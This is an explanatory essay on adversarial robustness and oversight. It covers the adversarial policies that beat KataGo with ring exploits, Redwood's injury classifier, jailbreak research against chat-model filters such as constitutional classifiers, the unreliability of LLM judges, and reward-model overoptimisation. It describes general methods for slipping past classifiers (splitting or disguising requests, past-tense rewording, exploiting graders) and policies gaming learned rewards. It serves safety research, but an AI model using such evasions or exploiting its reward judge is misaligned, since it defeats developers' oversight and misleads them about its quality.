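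KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. Wu explains its design in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position, predicts good next moves, and evaluates the position by estimating how likely each player is to win.

The network can play on its own, but KataGo normally adds *tree search*. The program tries the moves the network suggests, then the likely replies, then the replies to those, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. If a move that looked good leads to positions with poor scores, the program turns to another. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

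KataGo learns by playing against itself, using search to find better moves than its network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, and the improved network makes search stronger in the next round of games.

This set-up ought to favour robustness. Go is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so self-play rewards each side for finding the other's weaknesses. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Search also provably approaches optimal play as computation grows without limit, whatever errors the network makes. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, a much narrower choice than altering 150,000 pixel values.

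### An adversary that plays badly and wins

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the network's parameters. It started with random parameters of its own and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, it first played early versions of KataGo without search, then later versions, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

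In the first successful exploit, the adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. After Wang and colleagues programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

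They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a different exploit, which also worked with the patch removed. This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one V100, a graphics processor), or about 14.0% of the computation they estimated for KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's cost lowers the share to 10%. In the final version of the paper, from 2023, the adversary's results against the unpatched program were:

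| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at ten million it needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search did make KataGo harder to beat, with the attack's win rate falling from 97.3% to 82% and 72% at the two highest settings. With only 50 games at each of those settings, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that.

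The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. For most of a lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the decisive capture.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still predicting their moves as if they were KataGo. One member of the team pointed out, in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack, that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank roughly in the world's top 250. Wu fed test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, and all three misjudged them badly.

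People could learn the strategy as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. By comparison, the world's strongest professional received two free stones and extra time when he faced KataGo in an official match in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

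### The ring

In the games the adversary wins, KataGo's stones form a large ring around a small group of adversary stones. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger, and loses it.

Wu's explanation, in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, begins with KataGo's network, which was *convolutional*, meaning that in most of its steps each point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. To count a group's liberties, such a network could pass running totals from stone to stone. A stone that receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass four to the west. This works if the group is a line or has branches. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties two or three times, so the group seems much safer than it is. A correct method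 would have to track which stones have already been counted, which takes up more of the network's capacity. Wu guesses that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to favour the harder method.

There is some evidence for this. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which closed or opened the ring, and found that the network's internal activity diverged sharply at one layer. Neither test shows that the network double-counts liberties, and Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general picture.

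A classifier that relies on a pattern that nearly always holds would naturally make the same mistake. The mistake is harder to excuse in a program that has played tens of millions of games, when a human beginner can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation.

### Three defences

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variation on the ring.

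In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further and added two of their own. They asked whether a defended program still made losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computation an attacker needed, and whether extra search during play could make up for the flaw. The table gives their most effective ring attack on each program under heavy search. The computation listed for each adversary includes the computation used for the earlier adversaries from which it was developed.

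| Program attacked | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the program's | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 467% | not given | 78% |

The two official KataGo networks had trained on ring positions for 12 and 17 months. The later one had also trained on positions from the attacks on the earlier one, but it still lost more than half its games to a new adversary at 65,536 visits. The ring in this attack was larger and more oblong than the original. Another adversary exploited a weakness that didn't involve a ring. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. One of the network's inputs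 marks the moves that this rule forbids. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits and took 6% as much compute to train as that network, but it worked less well against deeper search.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time. The ninth adversary, trained against the final version of KataGo, still often won, again with a ring. The differences between the rings were subtle to a human and made them no harder to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each kind almost separately.

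A new adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds of hardening did make some attacks require much more compute. They may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the version from before the hardening beat the hardened one in 66% of games with equal search.

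Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. This would require either a way to find attacks with less computation or a program that learns more from each one.

The third defence tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained the program from scratch for 563 GPU-days and estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining. After about 410 more GPU-days of training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the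 table is high mostly because the new program had trained only briefly, while the adversary's total includes the compute used for the original attack on KataGo.

Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that trains only against itself never faces an opponent that plays differently, so it won't learn to defend a ring if it can't attack one. This fits the part of Wu's explanation about rare data. Training against a varied population of opponents might avoid the problem, but nobody has shown this for Go at KataGo's level.

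### KataGo since the attacks

Changing the network's architecture may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This network reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% and also played better in general. However, earlier defences had achieved even larger reductions against a given adversary, then failed against a newly trained one.

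KataGo has kept improving. Its training log records a larger type of network in May 2024 and a still larger one in April 2026, and the project released transformer-based networks later in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is evidence about ordinary play, where KataGo was already strong, and doesn't show whether the new networks resist adversarial attacks.

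In the Go Magic interview, given before the transformer release, Wu said that KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because people had added many examples by hand. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Liberties, eye shapes and neighbouring groups can combine in so many ways that some arrangement with a large enough ring will still defeat the network. The added examples make KataGo much better for people reviewing their games, but an adversary can still exploit the positions it gets wrong.

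### What more search can do for a judge

Several alignment proposals try to strengthen a judge by letting it think for longer or consult copies of itself, as iterated amplification does. Tree search is similar to both. At 65,536 visits, KataGo runs the same network tens of thousands of times to choose a single move.

Sixteen times as much search cut the adversary's win rate from 65% to 27% against the December 2023 network, but only from 75% to 56% against the May 2024 network. Search corrects the network when it goes far enough ahead to reach the capture. However, the network also selects which lines to search and scores the positions where search stops, so a mistake it makes about every ring can affect the whole tree. Gupta and Joshi's point about correlated judges applies here in an extreme form, because every evaluation comes from the same network.

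Go is also a favorable case for this approach because a search that reaches the end of the game can score the result by the rules instead of relying on the network's evaluation. A language model that splits a question about a long report into sub-questions often has no comparable check, so it can keep building on its own answers without reaching a fact that would expose an error.

Training an adversary on a tenth of its victim's training budget is expensive for a hobbyist, but in scalable oversight, developers may well spend more on training the policy than on training the judge. However, the Go adversaries trained against frozen opponents. If developers kept updating the judge, the policy would have to keep adapting its attacks. Tseng and colleagues list defences of this kind as options but did not test them.

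### Would a more general system have the same blind spots?

Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo was trained only on Go, almost entirely on its own games, whereas a general model learns from text by millions of people and so is less likely to share one player's habits. Wu observes that people usually understand the ring after a few examples, while a network like KataGo's needs many. A language model can also take in an explanation of a weakness, so it might behave more like a person.

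*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats this possibility as serious but doubtful, partly because language models in 2022 remained exploitable after substantial adversarial training. Those models were far weaker than today's, so they are poor evidence about the eventual effects of generality. A better reason for doubt is that an attacker has far more options against a general system than against a Go program, where each turn allows at most 362 moves.

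An explanation also helps only after someone has found the flaw. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo heavily for about three years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring.

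## Safeguards on chat models

Companies that run chat models have a commercial reason to want robust judges, because some users try hard to get answers the models are meant to withhold. *Refusal training* teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests, so it judges each request as it responds. Many companies add a separate classifier that screens the conversation and can block it. A prompt that gets past these safeguards is a *jailbreak*. The attacker here is usually a person, often helped by a program, rather than a policy in training.

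### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to build a text classifier that would not fail even once in deployment, whatever the input. The project used a harmless task as practice for settings where one failure could be catastrophic. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. People could check single examples reliably, but checking every output was impractical, which is also why RLHF uses a reward model.

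Redwood trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly fan fiction, then ran three rounds of adversarial training. Hired writers composed injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. Finally, the writers used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. At the end of each round, Redwood trained a new classifier on all the examples so far.

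Redwood could also set a strict threshold, because the story generator could try again after a rejection. The finished system rejected any continuation to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This discarded about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

The final classifier missed two (less than 0.1%) of the 2,447 injurious snippets in an ordinary test set of 100,033. The classifier from before adversarial training had also missed two. The two classifiers differed only when writers tried to fool them. The average time writers needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. An ordinary test set therefore could not detect the improvement, and it did not show that a person could still fool the final classifier within an hour.

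Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had made the classifier more robust to attacks like those in its training data but had not eliminated failures. The writers' later examples were mostly borderline, such as an implied death. But when the researchers attacked the classifier with different tactics, it still accepted some direct injuries. Redwood later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim. Some of the measured gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the attackers' style, much as KataGo had to learn each kind of ring almost separately.

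### How text differs from images

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the attacker's problem as

δ*(x) = max_x̃∈C(x) d(f(x), f(x̃)).

Here x is the original input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how far the model's output changes. Any attack gives a lower bound on this worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. With images, C(x) is a small box of pixel changes and d only records whether the label changed. With a chat model, C(x) contains every possible text, and no formula for d separates a harmful answer from a vague or useless one, a distinction people also disagree about. Certification methods have not scaled to large language models, so only the lower bound is available, and a weak attack can leave it well below the true worst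 case.

Automatic attacks are weaker on text than on images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but text consists of discrete *tokens* (words or pieces of words), with no small steps between them. The attack has to search through combinations of tokens, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the text. In early 2025, human jailbreakers still outperformed automatic attacks, which often failed even against undefended models. Schwinn and colleagues infer that testing with automatic attacks overestimates robustness.

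Text also lacks a useful check on evaluations that is available for images. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always replace it with a different one, so if a defence survives such an attack, the test must be faulty. An unlimited attack on a chat model, however, can fail because the search is poor.

A filter can check a chat model's answer before the user sees it, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with image classifiers, whose output is a label with nothing to inspect. Even so, in 2025 researchers designed adaptive attacks against a dozen published language-model defences and got past most of them, much as earlier attacks had defeated image defences.

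### Larger models

Carlini's hope that text might prove easier to defend would be more plausible if larger models were more robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether robustness increases with size in two families of models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as detecting spam, where a program could check whether an attack had succeeded. The main attacks added a short string of tokens, chosen by search, to the end of the input.

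Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. In one model family, attacks on film review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another, even though it had over 50 times as many parameters. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

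Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more computation. They were also more robust when the attack string moved slightly earlier in the input. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string moved to the very beginning.

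Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their measurements roughly follow

A ∝ D^s, with s < 1,

for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to spend only about 1.4 times as much. For a model of a given size, then, the attacker comes out ahead when both double their budgets. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the upper hand. That is an extrapolation from one type of attack and from models far smaller than today's best. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger models cost more to attack without becoming correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

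### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing more steps made two early OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to fool. Neither model had adversarial training for the tasks.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage. The attacker could write nearly anything in the passage and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. At any given attack strength, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model had to read. In a few cases, the success rate rose at first, apparently because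 the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker who could directly optimise the model's internal representation of the passage remained quite effective at the reasoning levels tested.

Extra reasoning did little against requests for harmful information. An attacking program allowed up to 25 attempts usually succeeded within a few, however long the model reasoned. The program tended to remove any sign of bad intent from the request, so the model's rules might allow an answer that the grader still counted as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more thought but cannot fix a vague one that way. The distinction is fair, but alignment schemes use trained models as judges largely because nobody can write the rules down clearly.

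Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Successful prompts carried over to other levels less often as reasoning increased, but the top three levels were almost the same. Doubling the number of attempts needed helps, but only modestly against a program that can make thousands of them.

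Later work narrowed the result. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because it has trained on attacked data. Extra reasoning therefore seems to work better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement.

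### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most extensive tests of filters against human attackers. Its *constitutional classifiers* are based on a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write example conversations for each rule, then varied them by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They trained one classifier on these examples to screen prompts and another to screen answers. The second classifier reassesses the answer with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

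The design is meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, meaning single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A non-expert would need many correct answers in a row to build such a weapon, so blocking most of them may be enough. This requirement is weaker and more realistic than never making a mistake.

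Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got a prototype safeguarded model to answer all ten test questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

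The most successful testers mainly exploited the scoring, as a policy exploits a flawed reward. A language model compared each answer with a list of expected points. Some testers reworded a dangerous question until it was close to harmless, and others elicited very long answers that happened to include many of the points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target the weakest component, which here seemed to be the evaluation.

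A cheaper version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. Sharma and colleagues published those results before any human testers had targeted this version, so the thousands of hours of testing were done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

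The same study suggests that refusal training adds little once attackers have adapted to it. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model without refusal training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, compared with about 14% for a model with it. The input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. All the rates are low partly because many testers had already made the question less harmful.

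### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers in further testing got past the two-classifier design. They spread a request across a longer text or disguised the answer, so that neither classifier's half of the conversation looked clearly harmful. Disguise also makes the model less accurate, because the model has to work through it. On a set of difficult science questions, two such techniques reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

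The successor judges the answer together with the prompt, in what Cunningham and colleagues call an *exchange classifier*. To save computation, they put a cheap classifier in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final system, this first check is a *linear probe*. It takes the chat model's own internal activity ψ while the model is writing and computes

p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

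where training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The chat model has already computed ψ, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

The errors of the probe and the classifier also overlapped less than those of two classifiers. This partly addresses the problem of correlated judges, because a second judge helps more if it uses different information.

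The table shows how many serious flaws were found in each version. A serious flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Serious flaws | Attempts | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
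| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. The savings in computation are large and well measured, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious flaws. Even at that rate, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, assuming flaws turned up independently. The test questions, bounty and guarded models also changed between versions.

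The bounty programme did not attract the strongest attackers. It produced no universal jailbreak of the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR AI for testing various versions, but do not say what each found.

Filters have since had to address more kinds of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. It also published a detailed list of the harms these classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter than weapons chemistry because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

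### Scoring the attacks

Most of these success rates depend on a judge, usually a language model, that decides whether an answer was harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on more than 6,000 answers that various attacks had drawn from four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was right on 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's, although both models had received the same unmodified requests. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not help much. Combining judges did not help much either, because on some questions they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

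The near-chance figure comes from filtered data. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of the answers in a typical test, so the four judges would do much better on unfiltered data. But the flagged answers are the ones that determine a reported success rate, because a standard evaluation counts an attack as successful as soon as a judge flags one answer.

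Repeated sampling makes this worse, because every extra answer is another chance for the judge to count a failed attack as a success. One attack in the study sampled up to 10,000 answers per question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for these false positives by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the sampling attack had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Collecting several flagged answers per question, instead of stopping at the first, also made the results more reliable.

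False positives make a model look less robust than it is, while the weak automatic attacks that Schwinn and colleagues describe make it look more robust. These errors may not cancel out, since both vary with the model and the attack. A new defence may score better because it resists attacks, because the attack is poorly suited to it, or because the judge misclassifies its style of answer. Companies also update their models and judges without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the measurement.

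Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose simpler targets for research. One is to train a model to withhold a secret unless the prompt contains a particular hidden phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, and a program could check whether an attack had found one. This would measure the strength of attacks without requiring a definition of harm. They acknowledge that simple tests can miss what matters in practice. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request into the past tense bypassed the safeguards of most leading models of the time, which automatic attacks had not revealed.

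### When the policy is the attacker

A policy in training can make far more attempts than human testers. A run that scores 500 answers at each of 2,000 steps makes a million attempts, about five times as many as testers made against Anthropic's final filter. Each of the testers' attempts was probably more effective than one of a policy's early ones, because the testers were trying to break the filter. However, the policy receives a score for every answer, and training reinforces whatever scores well, even by luck. The testers learned much less from a typical failure.

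The judge also has a harder task than a weapons filter, which only has to recognise one kind of content. A reward model, or a language model used as a training reward, has to rank all answers on any subject. Redwood's strict threshold worked because the story generator could discard good continuations with little harm. In training, a judge that rejected many good answers would steer the policy away from them.

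A judge scoring a policy's answers is in some ways easier to defend than a chat model facing human jailbreakers. Jailbreakers write the prompt and can use it to set up a code for the answer to follow, whereas a policy usually controls only its answer. A policy that a KL penalty keeps close to ordinary text is also unlikely to produce elaborate disguises by chance. Developers can also stop a run, inspect the highest-scoring answers and retrain the judge, provided they can recognise the error.

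## Reward models trained on human preferences

RLHF routinely puts a learned judge under optimisation pressure, so researchers have been able to measure what happens as that pressure grows. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number, R(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. They fit it to people's choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

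P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)))

If the first answer scores two points higher than the second, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers the first. Only the difference between the scores affects this prediction, so a score of 5 has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The policy then trains to maximise

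R(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original policies give to the answer. Averaged over the policy's answers, the second term is the KL penalty, and λ sets its strength.

### How true reward rises and then falls

To see when this training stops helping, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge the policy's latest answers, which takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the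 gold model.

At first both scores rose. With more optimisation the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell, which is called *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The original policy scores zero. The constant α reflects how much true reward the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both constants depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

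Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N. The true reward peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where it is 1.25. For best-of-N the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this distance corresponds to about 1,400 samples. At d = 5, the true reward is back to zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the original policy's, although their proxy scores have kept rising. Reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-N is therefore a fairly safe way to use a flawed proxy, because optimizing very far with it takes an impractical number of samples.

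Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling can. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence to reach a given true reward, so KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare optimisation pressure between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the true-reward curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

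Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Why does the true reward fall at all, when it could just level off? Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and true quality rises by only a fraction

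Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

of the rise in the proxy's score. This is disappointing, but it never makes the answers worse. A fall requires the relation between score and quality to change as the policy moves into unfamiliar territory. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, and the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to errors of this kind. They did not think their policies were capable of manipulating the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may break down for policies that are.

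### What larger reward models and more data change

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, but β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly encouraging, because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy faster, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

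More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the proxies, but using four times as many comparisons improved them substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the greatest possible gain in true reward from M comparisons is

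σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a fact about random draws. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data cannot support further optimisation, and the policy is likely to start exploiting the proxy's errors.

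The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise, so the experiment matters more than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true reward each proxy achieved with best-of-N. The peak grew in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula fitted barely better than log M, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns diminish steeply either way. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

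### Robustness tests and adversarial training

A gold model is convenient because it can score everything, but experiments with one don't show how exploitable developers' own reward models are. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the items of a standard reward-model benchmark in 28 ways, from simple paraphrases to more adversarial changes, and measured how often each model still ranked the better answer first. Accuracy dropped substantially, in many cases to below random guessing. Of seven reward models of the standard type, the one that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out that some changes, such as converting text to speech and back, may not preserve the meaning, so some of the drops may not be mistakes.

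A policy's answers are not limited to a fixed list of changes, so Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary earned reward for answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. For comparison, they also trained a policy in the ordinary way for three times as long as was useful. An attack succeeded if the target reward model ranked an answer above one that human raters preferred.

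| Reward model attacked | Success of the overtrained policy | Success of the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

These were among the best reward models of the time, and their errors were crude. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Each rate is based on about 50 examples, but the gap between the two columns is far too large to be chance. Ordinary training exposed many fewer of the errors than an adversary searching for them did.

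Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the adversary's answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and repeated the process. After two rounds the adversary no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on the original for two to three times as many steps as before. The best true reward they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a wider margin for error. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. As with Redwood's injury classifier, the improvement hardly showed on a standard benchmark, where the hardened model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%.

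Hardened versions of KataGo also beat every earlier attack and then lost to new ones, which is a reason for caution about the adversary's defeat. The adversary also relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any bad answer that both overrate.

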